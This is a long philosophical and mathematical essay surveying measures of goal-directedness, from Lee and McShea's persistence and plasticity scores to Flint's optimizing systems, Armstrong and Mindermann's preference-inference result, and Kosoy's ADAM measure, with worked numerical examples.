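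Bedau, who used pendulums as counterexamples to Nagel's condition, also considered a condition he drew from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, that the causal connection between a disturbance and its correction must not be simple and direct. Bedau responded with a more elaborate pendulum. It hangs from a balloon, and its steel bob dangles on a rubber band above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The temperature around it, and so the length of the band, varies with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connection is very indirect, but the system is still a pendulum. Bedau concluded that no amount of added complexity turns a system without a goal into one with a goal. Later dynamical theorists mostly stopped looking for a sharp boundary and treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

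### Measuring persistence and plasticity

The biologist Daniel McShea asked how goal-directed systems are built rather than how to define them. His answer, *field theory*, is that the system moves inside a larger field that directs it. A bacterium swims through a chemical gradient, for example, and *Field goals* describes a sunflower whose head follows the sun only as long as sunlight falls on it. A field extends over a wide area, so it can guide a system from many starting points and redirect one that strays, which helps to explain plasticity and persistence. But the bowl and gravity seem to guide and redirect the marble in the same way, so field theory does not exclude it.

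Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, proposed a way to measure both properties. Persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R),

where N is the number of moves a system makes, G is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the fraction that would do so if it moved at random. R depends on the surroundings, since a bacterium at the edge of a dish has few ways to move except inward. Random movement scores 0 on average, and a system that always moves closer scores 1.

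One dynamical account measures plasticity by plotting the length of a system's path to the goal against its starting distance, fitting a straight line, and dividing 1 by the slope. A system that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If each extra centimeter of distance adds two centimeters to the path, plasticity is 0.5.

Lee and McShea first tried this on recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily toward one end. These bacteria swim straight for a while, then tumble into a random new direction, and they swim longer between tumbles when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea noted each bacterium's position every half second, which gave them about 265,000 moves. In most of the channel, only 51 to 53 percent of moves went up the gradient. To measure plasticity, they drew an arbitrary goal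 line across the channel and used only the bacteria that reached it.

In the second demonstration, a person slid one finger along the lines of a 17-by-9 grid on a metal plate, looking for a heat source hidden underneath. Over 40 searches, the person began to feel the heat about four grid units (10 centimeters) away. Between three and four units from the source, 85 of 120 moves (71 percent) brought the finger closer, compared with the 44 percent expected from random movement. Persistence at that distance was therefore (0.708 − 0.442) / (1 − 0.442), or 0.48.

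| | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | about 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.71 for one goal line, 0.50 for another |
| Person | about 0.1 to 0.5 within 12 units | 0.18 |

The bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, and the person had the reverse. Lee and McShea infer that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. They give little weight to the difference between the species because the two set-ups were so different. The calculation slightly underestimates the person's plasticity because it compares steps along grid lines with straight-line distances. A heat source three units across and four up is five units away in a straight line but takes at least seven steps to reach, so even a perfect searcher would score less than 1. This can explain only a small part of the person's low score.

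A marble in a bowl of honey would score higher than either. It moves straight to the bottom from any starting point, so its persistence and plasticity are both 1. Lee and McShea need not see this as a failure, because they intend the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they set no score above which a system counts as goal-directed. Using the measures also requires knowing where the goal is. They are useful for comparing bacteria in different gradients, or the same person when rested and when tired, but they don't answer the universality charge.

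### Flint's optimizing systems

The honey-covered marble scores so well because the measures depend on how direct its path is, not on whether it can overcome obstacles. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) puts more weight on obstacles. It defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from any configuration in a larger basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations.

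The system includes both the things that do the work and the things they work on. Flint imagines a sealed chamber containing builders, food, a blueprint and building materials. Left alone, the contents move toward a configuration that includes a house. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. If someone scrambles the atoms thoroughly enough, no builders remain and no house appears.

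Flint describes such systems in three ways:

- *Robustness* is the number of dimensions along which someone can disturb the system without changing where it is heading, and the size of the disturbance it can absorb along each.
- *Duality* is the extent to which the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it optimizes. A robot moving a vase divides easily. A tree doesn't, because no one part of it is responsible for growing the rest.
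- *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target and leave it just as good at reaching it. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the vase somewhere else. To give a tree leaves of a different shape, someone would have to edit the DNA in all its cells at once.

The essay's first example is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, *x*, and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x* is the right answer. If the first guess is 1, the first step changes it to 1.004, and it eventually settles at about 1.41421. If someone overwrites the current guess with 3 while the program is running, the next step changes it to 2.916, and it continues down to the same answer. This is unusual, since most programs crash or give a wrong result when someone changes a variable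 they are using.

The basin is smaller than Flint implies by saying that any initial guess will do. With the essay's step size of 0.001, the program finds the square root of 2 from any guess between 0 and about 15.8. From −3 it goes to −1.41421, and from 25 it overshoots by more at each step until the numbers are too large for the computer. The program still fits the definition, which allows a basin to have an edge.

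A ball in a valley also fits the dynamical definition of goal-directedness. The basin is every place in the valley where the ball could start, and the targets are the lowest points. The ball recovers from changes to its position or speed but not from much else. A barrier would stop it, and a cube in its place would not roll.

Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The basin and the targets stay the same, but the system is more robust because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. The system also has new weaknesses. Flipping one bit in the robot's memory might disable it, and reversing the sign in a critical calculation might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Without the robot, very few microscopic changes would stop the ball from rolling downhill.

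A satellite does not qualify because, if something knocks it slightly off course, it enters a new orbit and does not tend to return to the old one. (Elsewhere the essay contradicts this by giving a satellite as an example of a system that settles into a stable loop. A pendulum clock would have been a better example.) Billiard balls do not qualify either. Friction brings them to rest, but moving one in mid-roll changes where they all end up.

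Flint says that the ball shows a weak degree of optimization and the ball with the robot a stronger one, with a continuous range of systems between them. This gives up the yes-or-no verdict that Nagel wanted, but it reasonably answers the complaint that the definition carries no information, because the satellite, the ball, and the ball with the robot all get different scores.

The scale doesn't show where having a goal begins. Some philosophers put that point low on the scale. Tugby, for example, suggests in *Teleology* (2024) that the water cycle and the rock cycle might well be goal-directed systems. Flint classes the tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent, so his definition of an optimizing system covers more than goal-directedness. He suggests that retargetability may be a sign of something like an agent. It would at least distinguish the ball from a thermostat,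 which someone can retarget by turning the dial slightly.

### Improbable results

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a measure based only on the result. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a process counts as optimization if the world ends up in a state that an agent ranks highly and that would be unlikely to arise spontaneously. The amount of optimization, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the actual one.

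Suppose a librarian wants the eight volumes of an encyclopedia in numerical order, and prefers arrangements with fewer pairs out of order. There are 40,320 ways to arrange the volumes, so if the librarian succeeds, the score is log₂ 40,320, or 15.3 bits. If two neighboring volumes are swapped, the perfect arrangement and the seven with one such swap are all at least as good as the result, so the score is log₂ (40,320/8), or 12.3 bits.

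The calculation requires a ranking of the outcomes. If an observer may choose the ranking after looking at the shelf, any arrangement can come first and score 15.3 bits, including one that a toddler produced. The indicator utility function raises the same problem. Flint's test instead checks whether the books return to their original order after someone swaps two volumes. If nobody looks after the shelf, the volumes will still be swapped the next day, however improbable the original order was.

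"Spontaneously" also needs an interpretation. Suppose a ball could be at any of 1,000 equally likely places in a valley and ends up at the lowest. This result scores about 10 bits relative to a random placement, whether or not a robot helped. But if the baseline is what gravity would have done anyway, the ball alone scores 0, and a robot adds to the score only when a barrier would have kept the ball from the bottom.

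Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, pointed out that some definitions of optimization would count a bottle cap as an optimizer. If ten water molecules could move freely around a sealed room with twice the volume of the bottle, the chance of finding all ten inside the bottle would be 1 in 1,024, so a cap that keeps them there could be credited with 10 bits of optimization. Under Flint's definition, the cap does no optimizing, because the molecules stay in the bottle only if they start there. The basin is therefore no larger than the target, and a molecule moved outside does not go back in.

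Filan also asked whether a person's liver is optimizing that person's income, since the person needs a liver to earn money. Flint replied that this is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. In Flint's account, the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it. This avoids an absurd answer, but it also means we often can't use the definition to tell whose goal a target is.

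### Pandemics, vacuum bubbles and learning

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argued in a review of the essay that its definition mostly restates the standard concept of an attractor and that the clause about perturbations is redundant. Her main criticism was that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer toward an outcome in a class of possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. If someone secretly swaps a robot's left and right controls, the robot can discover this after a few bad turns and compensate, but a ball cannot learn anything.

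The omission matters to Kosoy because Flint hoped to identify the systems that could reshape the world. If robust movement toward a target is enough to count as optimizing, bacteria are optimizing for infection and a warming climate may be optimizing for heat. A *vacuum bubble*, a hypothetical region in which empty space has dropped to a lower energy and which would expand and destroy everything it reached, would also count as an optimizer. These dangers have little in common with a misaligned AI system, and protecting people from them requires quite different measures.

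Requiring a system to learn would exclude the ball and the vacuum bubble. Pandemics are harder to classify, because a population of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic can evolve resistance, which looks at least a little like learning. A theorist would also have to specify which environments a system must cope with. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence averages an agent's performance over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight, so using it would bring description length into the dynamical account too.

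Flint's partial defense is that the definition was never meant to capture agency. He agreed in discussion with readers that a black hole swallowing a galaxy would meet the definition, and that the definition was therefore not yet a good account of what an agent is. This makes his position consistent with Kosoy's, but it weakens the reply to the triviality objection. A small target and a wide basin may be part of what it takes to have a goal, but the black hole has both, which suggests that they are not sufficient.

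A large basin and robustness may not even be necessary for optimization. A program can minimize (*x* − 3)² by solving for 3 algebraically, without trying worse values first. If someone then changes the stored answer to 5, it stays 5. Many people would say that this program optimizes, even though it doesn't move toward a target and can't recover from a disturbance.

Kosoy and others also thought that a utility function would be more natural than a set of targets. A person who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target speed, because they would always rather go faster. Flint answered that if any ranking of states is allowed, every system moves up some ranking, so everything counts as an optimizing system. Using a set of targets makes the definition less flexible, but it also rules out the construction that Dewey and Shah used. Someone still has to choose the set, and it must be small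 compared with the basin.

*A Matter of Time* sets a narrower requirement, that a living system maintain the conditions of its own existence. If we applied this requirement to all systems, it would exclude the marble, which exists just as securely halfway up the bowl as at the bottom. It would also exclude a homing torpedo, which destroys itself when it reaches its target.

### Whether the universe is an optimizing system

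According to the second law of thermodynamics, the universe is moving toward maximum entropy, a state in which matter and energy are spread almost evenly. It seems to approach this state from any starting point, and nothing people do will prevent it. If this made the universe an optimizing system, it would be the most robust one.

Flint replies that the target is too big. Almost every possible configuration of the universe is close to maximum entropy, so the target includes nearly the whole basin. He concludes that the universe is not an optimizing system, or is an extremely weak one.

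For example, suppose a box holds 100 gas molecules and we record only which half of the box each one is in. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, and about 96.5 percent of them have between 40 and 60 molecules on the left. A gas that spreads out until it is in that range has reached a target of −log₂ 0.965, or about 0.05 bits. A gas that collected entirely in the left half would have reached a target of 100 bits.

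Some readers of the essay disagreed. One argued that a system that gets nearly everything into its target should count as a strong optimizer, but a target that takes up most of the available space is hard to miss. A better objection is that nobody describes a gas one molecule at a time. If we record only *how many* molecules are on the left, there are 101 possibilities, of which 21 are in the range from 40 to 60. The same target is now worth log₂ (101/21), or about 2.3 bits. Similarly, a metal bar that starts with any uneven pattern of heat ends up at a uniform temperature, which looks like a very small target if we count patterns of temperature.

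Counting every microscopic state causes the opposite problem, because then the builders in their sealed chamber do not qualify as goal-directed. As with the marble and the molecules around it, volume is conserved, so the states in a large basin can't all end up in a smaller target. The builders produce an orderly house, but they also turn food into heat, and the warm air can be in far more microscopic states than before.

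Flint recognizes that everything in a sealed chamber will eventually decay into a uniform gas, and he suggests two refinements to the definition. The first is to ask only whether the system approaches its target within a certain time. This deals with the eventual decay but not with the volume, which stays the same at every moment. The second is to assume an external power source. This helps if heat can also escape, but the chamber is then no longer closed, and Flint wanted closed systems so that nothing outside could do the optimizing. A defender could instead keep the chamber sealed and count only the positions of the bricks, but would then need a reason for leaving out the air.

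## Whether simplicity depends on the choice of language

Stance-based accounts dismiss contrived goals because such goals take many bits to describe, but the number of bits depends on the language. Sorting a list takes one word in a programming language that has a sorting command and several lines in one that doesn't. A language could likewise have a one-letter word for wanting to stay at the center of the civilized world, and the desire in Dennett's lectern example would then take very few bits to describe. Anyone who relies on simplicity needs either a reason to ignore such a language or a proof that the choice of language makes little difference.

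### The invariance theorem

The invariance theorem, which *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) cites in defining complexity, limits how much simplicity can depend on the choice of language. It applies to *universal* languages, in which a programmer can write any procedure that a computer can carry out. Nearly all general-purpose programming languages are universal. For any two universal languages, the lengths of an object's shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the same for every object.

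Suppose A and B are universal languages, and an interpreter for B written in A is 1,500 bits long. Putting the interpreter in front of any B program produces an A program that does the same thing. So the shortest description of anything in A is at most 1,500 bits longer than its shortest description in B. Likewise, if an interpreter for A written in B is 2,000 bits long, the shortest description in B is at most 2,000 bits longer than the shortest in A.

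This difference matters little for large objects. An extra 1,500 bits adds only 0.15 percent to the description of a million coin flips, so the record has no short description in either A or B. But "keep the room warm" might take only 30 bits in one language and, consistent with the theorem, 1,530 in another. The choice of language can affect comparisons even more. Moving from B to A might lengthen one description by 1,500 bits and shorten its rival by 2,000, so their ranking is certain to stay the same only if their lengths differ by more than 3,500 bits.

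There is also no upper limit on the length of an interpreter. We can modify any ordinary language so that the program "0" outputs the lectern's contrived utility function and every other program must start with a thousand 1s. The new language is still universal, but the lectern's goal takes one bit and everything else takes a thousand more bits than before.

Less artificial choices of language can matter too. When the triangle in the gridworld of Orseau and colleagues went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description fitted better than the device description by 6.85 nats, or about 10 bits, which gave odds of about 940 to 1 for an agent. If each bit halves a description's weight, a language that makes every goal 10 bits longer divides those odds by 1,024, so they slightly favor a device. Ten bits is one word in a language with about a thousand equally long words. The largest gap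 in any of the five runs was about 37 bits, or four words.

An observer can prevent this reversal by rescaling the goals' weights to add up to 1, because the same penalty on every goal then cancels out. But rescaling doesn't help if the language lengthens the magenta goal by 11 bits and leaves the other three unchanged.

More observation helps only if the descriptions make different predictions. If the triangle kept heading for balloons all week, and no device on the observer's list could do the same, the evidence for an agent would eventually outweigh any fixed difference in description length. But an indicator utility function predicts the same behavior as the policy inside it, so more observation can't help choose between them, and that verdict will always depend on the language.

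### Grue and natural properties

Philosophers know this problem from an example Nelson Goodman published in 1955, given here with a later date. A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. But "all emeralds are grue" implies that emeralds first examined in 2100 or later will be blue.

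Rejecting "grue" because its definition is longer and mentions a date depends on treating "green" and "blue" as basic words. A language could instead have "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, where "bleen" describes things that are blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. In that language, "green" has to be defined as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen", so its definition is the one that is longer and mentions a date.

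The simplicity of a goal can also depend on the language used to describe it. A thermostat that has always kept a room at 20 degrees might have the goal of keeping it at 20 degrees until 2100 and at 5 degrees afterward. In a language with a single word for that pattern of temperatures, this goal would be simpler to describe than keeping the room at 20 degrees permanently.

Goodman answered that "green" is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in far more successful predictions. This is a good reason to keep using it, but entrenchment is a fact about people's habits. If simplicity depended on entrenchment, whether a thermostat has a goal would depend partly on what English speakers have found worth naming, whereas Dennett wanted it to be a fact about the system.

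David Lewis offered a less human-centered answer in 1983, in "New Work for a Theory of Universals". He argued that some properties are more *natural* than others, because things that share them really resemble each other. The most natural properties are those that physics treats as fundamental, such as mass and charge. The longer a property's definition in terms of these, the less natural it is. Lewis applied this to desires as well as to emeralds. He argued that an interpreter should assume that a person wants a long life, rather than a long life if born on any day but Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if born on a Monday.

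If Lewis is right, the choice of language is not arbitrary, because one vocabulary fits the world better than the others. But in that vocabulary, with terms like mass and charge, a definition of "cheese" would be enormous, and so would a mechanical description of a mouse. Nobody can write out either, so nobody can check which is shorter. A vocabulary also doesn't determine how many bits to assign to each word or rule of grammar, and in the gridworld ten bits were enough to change the result.

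In 2010 Markus Müller worked out a way to find the natural languages by mathematics alone and proved that it fails. The idea was that contrived languages should be hard to imitate, so computers that kept switching at random from imitating one machine to imitating another should spend most of their time on the natural ones. But the process never settles into stable proportions, so it gives no ranking.

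### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

Agreement on a language would not be enough to identify an agent's goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) consider a computer that is given a person's whole policy and has to infer what the person wants, when the person doesn't always act rationally. It has to split the policy into a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills and biases. A split fits the person if the planner, given that reward function, produces the person's policy.

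Every reward function fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces the person's policy. The obvious remedy is to choose the simplest split, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that three absurd splits are always about as simple as any other:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner ignores the reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
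- The person wants *not* to do what they do, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof starts from the simplest split that fits the policy. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three absurd splits. If the simplest split takes a million bits and these instructions take 50, each absurd split takes at most 1,000,050. The split that a sensible person would choose also takes at least a million bits, so it can be at most 50 bits shorter than any of the absurd ones.

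If a split of a person's behavior into wants and a planner fits, reversing both gives another split that fits. The person then has the opposite wants and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever it is given. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate opposite wants with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, and Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. In this hand, the reward functions for these two wants are exact opposites.

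In practice, one could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but reply that anyone who learns what she wants this way is already assuming a good deal about how people reason. The difference also matters more than it would in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by one of the two, points out that it makes no practical difference which of two physical theories we use if they always make the same predictions. But a friend who wanted to help Alice would do opposite things depending on whether she wanted to win.

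Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible split is longer than the absurd ones. To describe someone's biases, the planner has to include details that don't seem to follow from anything simpler. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, so a sensible split contains choices that the policy doesn't determine. These arguments are plausible but informal. Even without them, simplicity can't rule out the absurd splits, because those are proven to be nearly as simple as any.

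The proof assumes a language in which the few extra instructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann call such languages reasonable, and admit that some other language could write the sensible split as the single symbol "0". But someone would already have to know the sensible split to design that language.

Penalizing running time, as Orseau and colleagues suggested, doesn't exclude the absurd splits either. In the first split, the planner ignores the reward and runs as fast as the policy itself. In the second, the planner can avoid checking every possible action against the policy by including a shortcut that recognizes an indicator function and runs the policy inside it once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally long doesn't help, because one could use the first absurd split in some situations and the second in the rest.

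Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about what others want must share assumptions they did not learn from behavior. Most measures of goal-directedness build in such an assumption by fixing the planner in advance. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent usually takes the best action, which rules out the first and third splits. The second split remains, and only a penalty on long goals counts against it. MacDermott and colleagues assume less, because their measure also gives consistent failure the full score.

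### Why an optimal policy is hardly longer than its goal

The argument that simplicity reveals goals also has trouble with agents that make no mistakes. According to that argument, "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than any mechanical description of a strong Go player. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that this can't be true if descriptions are compared only by length.

Let U be an agent's utility function and ζ (zeta) its *prior*, the beliefs about its environment that it starts with. Adding the "interpreter" of Orseau and colleagues, a general planning procedure of *c* bits, turns U and ζ into a mechanical description of the optimal policy π, provided that a computer can finish the planning. Writing K for description length, we get

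K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + c.

The shortest mechanical description of the agent's behavior is at most *c* bits longer than a description of its goal and beliefs together, however complicated the behavior looks. The number *c* depends on the language but not on the agent.

Suppose that a chess network takes up a billion bytes, that 50,000 bytes of code trained it by making it play against itself for a year, and that a test for checkmate takes 100 bytes. Description length ignores running time, so the training code is a complete description of the network, provided that it also fixes every random choice made in training. The relevant comparison is therefore between 50,000 bytes and 100, not a billion and 100. Most of the difference comes from a training procedure that would work almost as well for other board games.

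*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a measure that runs into this limit. It defines an agent's *telos* as the amount by which a description of its purpose is shorter than a description of its behavior:

telos = (length of behavior + C) − (length of utility function + specification).

Here C is the small added complexity of turning a policy into its indicator function, so an agent whose best utility function is the indicator has a telos of about 0. The *specification* is the number of bits needed to pick out the agent's behavior from all those that are optimal for the utility function. This handles the utility function that is zero everywhere, because the specification then takes nearly as many bits as the behavior itself.

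By this measure, a pocket calculator has almost no telos, because a description of its goal must include the arithmetic it performs. An AI system that maximizes paperclips is supposed to have an enormous telos, because it responds to every obstacle in a complicated way but its goal is simple. But if a computer can work out those responses from the goal, the shortest description of the behavior is the goal plus a planner. The system's telos is then at most about the length of the planner, however complicated its responses are.

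The definition also requires the agent to be exactly optimal for the utility function. A real paperclip maximizer that once took a slightly worse route to the steelworks is not optimal for making paperclips. Its utility function would have to make that detour optimal, and a few thousand such mistakes would make the function's description very long.

Another approach is to compare how fast descriptions grow, because changing the language adds at most a constant to their length and so doesn't affect the rate of growth. Suppose a robot finds its way out of mazes. A table that gives one of four moves for each square takes 2 bits per square, so it takes 200 bits for a maze of 100 squares and 20,000 bits for a maze of 10,000. The description "Go to the exit" stays the same length for any maze.

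However, slow growth distinguishes short programs from long tables, not goals from mechanisms. The rule "keep your left hand on the wall" also stays the same length as mazes grow, and it gets a walker from the entrance to the exit of any maze whose walls all connect, without mentioning an exit. The rule "always turn left" stays the same length too, although it generally doesn't lead to the exit. The comparison also needs a series of increasingly large mazes, so an observer who wants to know whether one robot in one building has a goal must first decide what a larger version of the building would be.

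### Counting the cost of computation

Kosoy's solution was to count the work a machine has to do as well as the length of its program. She imagines a program that builds a circuit with limited memory, which then chooses the system's actions one step at a time. She counts five quantities: the length of the program, the size of the circuit, the depth or memory the circuit needs, and the time and memory the program uses to build it. For a neural network, the time and memory used for building are roughly those used for training. The policy's complexity, C(π), is a weighted sum of the five quantities.

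The total uses the logarithm of each time, so searching through 2ⁿ possible answers adds about as much to it as storing the right answer, which takes *n* bits.

A policy π has a *goal-directed intelligence* of at least *g* if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ for which every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

"At least as well" means that π′ has at least as high an expected utility, according to U and ζ. C(U) is the complexity of the utility function. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far ζ is from ζ₀, a standard prior that favors environments that are easy to describe and run. This term penalizes strange beliefs, as C(U) penalizes strange goals.

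Suppose that the simplest policy that plays Go at least as well as some program has a complexity of 5,000. If the utility function for winning at Go has a complexity of 400 and suitable beliefs have a complexity of 600, the program scores at least 4,000. With the indicator function, the score is about 0. It gives full marks only to the program's own behavior, which still has a complexity of 5,000, but the function contains a copy of the policy and so has a complexity of about 5,000 too. Zero reward fails for a different reason, since a machine that does nothing matches the program with almost no complexity. Beliefs like those in the worlds of McGregor and colleagues, where any departure from the policy leads to doom, also contain a copy of the policy and add at least as much complexity as they save.

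The stone gets a low score without any special rule. Lying still is very simple behavior, so no goal that explains it can be much simpler. Unlike the telos margin, the definition also allows for mistakes. A Go program that plays a few bad moves can still get a high score for having the goal of winning, as long as no simple program plays as well.

One critic argued in discussion that the definition could never give a high score. The critic reasoned that a policy could never be much more complex than its reward function, because a short wrapper can turn the indicator function back into the policy. Kosoy replied that this is true of the indicator function but not of every reward function, and that the definition uses whichever function gives the highest score.

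The reply works because it counts computation as well as length. Turning the indicator function into moves is easy, because the moves are already in it, while turning "win at Go" into good moves takes a great deal of searching. If length were all that counted, and a computer could do the searching, the critic's conclusion would follow from the inequality in the previous section.

### Scores that do not depend on the language

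Kosoy later decided that taking computation into account was not strictly necessary. Suppose ζ₀ is the *Solomonoff prior*, which combines every computable hypothesis about the environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, so a planning program based on it could never finish, and the inequality no longer limits the score.

Some policies then have an infinite score, because no computable policy does as well for their goal. Kosoy calls them perfectly goal-directed. A change of language adds or subtracts a fixed number of bits, which leaves an infinite score infinite, so the same policies are perfectly goal-directed in every universal language. By contrast, Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence can change drastically with the language. The ideal agent by that measure is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward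 under the Solomonoff prior. In some languages AIXI repeats one action forever, because its prior makes it expect that any other action will lead to the minimum reward forever.

But no real machine can be perfectly goal-directed. The program a machine runs does as well as the machine itself, so the machine's score can't exceed the length of that program by more than a constant. Suppose a machine has 1,024 internal states, two possible readings and two possible actions. For each state and reading, its program has to specify the next state (10 bits) and the action (1 bit). That takes 22 bits per state, or about 22,500 bits in all, so the machine's score can be only slightly higher than 22,500. A similar limit applies to every thermostat, mouse and AI system that can be described in finite memory.

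So the class that doesn't depend on the language contains nothing that anyone could build or encounter. For everything else, changing the language can still change the score by up to a constant. This matters less for high scores than for low ones. Suppose the change is at most 1,500 bits. A system that scores 20,000 will then stay far above a thermostat that scores 5, but whether the thermostat scores above a sundial may depend on the language. Kosoy seems content with this and writes that there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock.

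Her newer version appears in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, from 2023, under the name *algorithmic descriptive agency measure*, or ADAM:

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

Strictly, the maximum is a *supremum*, since the best value may be approached but never reached. The minimum is again over policies that do at least as well as π. M is a universal language, and the agent's prior is the Solomonoff prior for that language. So if an agent's beliefs seem natural only in an odd language, its description can include that language, which makes the description longer. The observer still has to measure all the lengths in some fixed language, and changing that language changes the score by up to a constant. Kosoy suggests reading the score as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

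Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann because of ADAM. She argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that behavior can reveal the utility function of a sufficiently agentic system, because contrived functions score about 0 and some other function scores much higher. But ADAM measures only how well a policy does by a utility function, so it excludes by assumption the reversed split, in which the planner pursues the opposite of its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this one of the extra assumptions they say are necessary.

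A high score also doesn't guarantee a single goal. Kosoy conjectured that if AIXI's policy is optimal for two utility functions, then near any history one function is a rescaled version of the other. A reader asked whether one could change a utility function in situations the policy never reaches without changing what is optimal. Kosoy agreed that this refuted the conjecture. If the policy never takes a certain action, the second function can be zero everywhere after that action, and the policy is still optimal. The table for the badly wired thermostat had a similar gap.

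Another reader found a problem with using program length alone. A program could approximate AIXI for some goal, with the approximation improving as a number *n* grows. Setting *n* to 10^(10^10) takes only a few symbols, so the program would be short even though it would pursue its goal very thoroughly, and ADAM would apparently give it a low score. The argument is only a sketch, but Kosoy accepted the point. She regards this form of ADAM as a toy model and expects a realistic one to account for how much computation a program uses.

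Including that penalty requires the five weights again, and the observer has to choose them too. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit, the penalty for a machine that performs 10²⁰ operations is about 66 bits, much less than the 1,500 bits by which the two languages might disagree. If each doubling adds 100 bits, the penalty is about 6,600 bits. An observer could base the weights on the actual cost of computing time and memory, but that cost depends on the hardware available that year and not on the system whose goals are in question.

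## Whether basin size depends on the choice of coordinates and perturbations

Dynamical accounts require a large basin, a small target and recovery from many kinds of disturbance, so they need a way to measure all three. A change of coordinates can make the same basin take up almost all of the state space or almost none of it, whereas a change of description language alters a description length by at most a constant.

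### A droplet by radius and by volume

In a simplified model, a water droplet in very damp air has a radius, *x*, between 0 and 1 millimeter. If *x* is below 0.5, the droplet evaporates. Otherwise, it grows until *x* is 1. (Real droplets have a similar threshold, but at a far smaller size.) The attractors are 0 and 1, and each basin covers half the range.

Another observer describes the droplet by its volume, *y*, as a fraction of the largest possible volume. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so *y* = *x*³ and the threshold is at 0.5³ = 0.125. The same droplets evaporate, and the attractors are still 0 and 1, but the first basin now covers 12.5 percent of the range instead of 50. Radius and volume are equally reasonable ways to describe a droplet. Less natural coordinates can give almost any basin size. If the coordinate is *x*¹⁰, the basin covers 0.1 percent of the range,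 and if it is the tenth root of *x*, the basin covers 93 percent.

The definition of an attractor depends only on whether states stay in a set, start near it and approach it. A continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse preserves all three properties. It also preserves Lyapunov functions, because each state keeps the same function value. Basin size can change, however, because a transformation such as cubing a coordinate can compress one end of its range and stretch the other.

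Some comparisons of size hold in all coordinates. A basin that includes every possible state always covers 100 percent of them. If raising the rim of a valley makes a ball return from new places as well as all the old ones, the basin has grown in any coordinates. A target can't be larger than its basin, because it lies inside it. But Flint's definition requires the target to be *small* compared with the basin, and their relative size depends on the coordinates. If the target is every droplet with a radius of at least 0.9, it takes up a fifth of its basin by radius (0.1 out of 0.5) and nearly a third by volume (0.271 out of 0.875).

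### Infinite spaces

Counting states would not require coordinates, but a continuous range contains infinitely many states. Matching each *x* with *x*/1000 pairs every number between 0 and 1 with exactly one number between 0 and 0.001, so the two ranges are the same size by count.

A digital computer has a finite number of states, but that number depends on how much memory the programmer set aside. A program that keeps setting an 8-bit variable to zero maps 256 possible values to one. With a 64-bit variable, it maps about 18 quintillion values to one, though the program is no more capable. A reader of Flint's essay generalized the problem by pointing out that anyone can add dummy variables to the description of a system and have them all reset to zero at every step. This makes the basin as large as they like while the target stays the same size.

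Infinite ranges cause a different problem. Flint's square-root program works for guesses between 0 and just under 16, which is not a meaningful percentage of an infinite number line. A change of coordinates can make an infinite range finite, but it can also make a region look like a target when it isn't one. If a ball is *x* meters down an endless slope and *y* = *x*/(1 + *x*), every position has a *y* between 0 and 1, and *y* approaches 1 as the ball rolls. The region above *y* = 0.99 looks like a tiny target that the ball reaches from every starting point, but it contains every position more than 99 meters down the slope.

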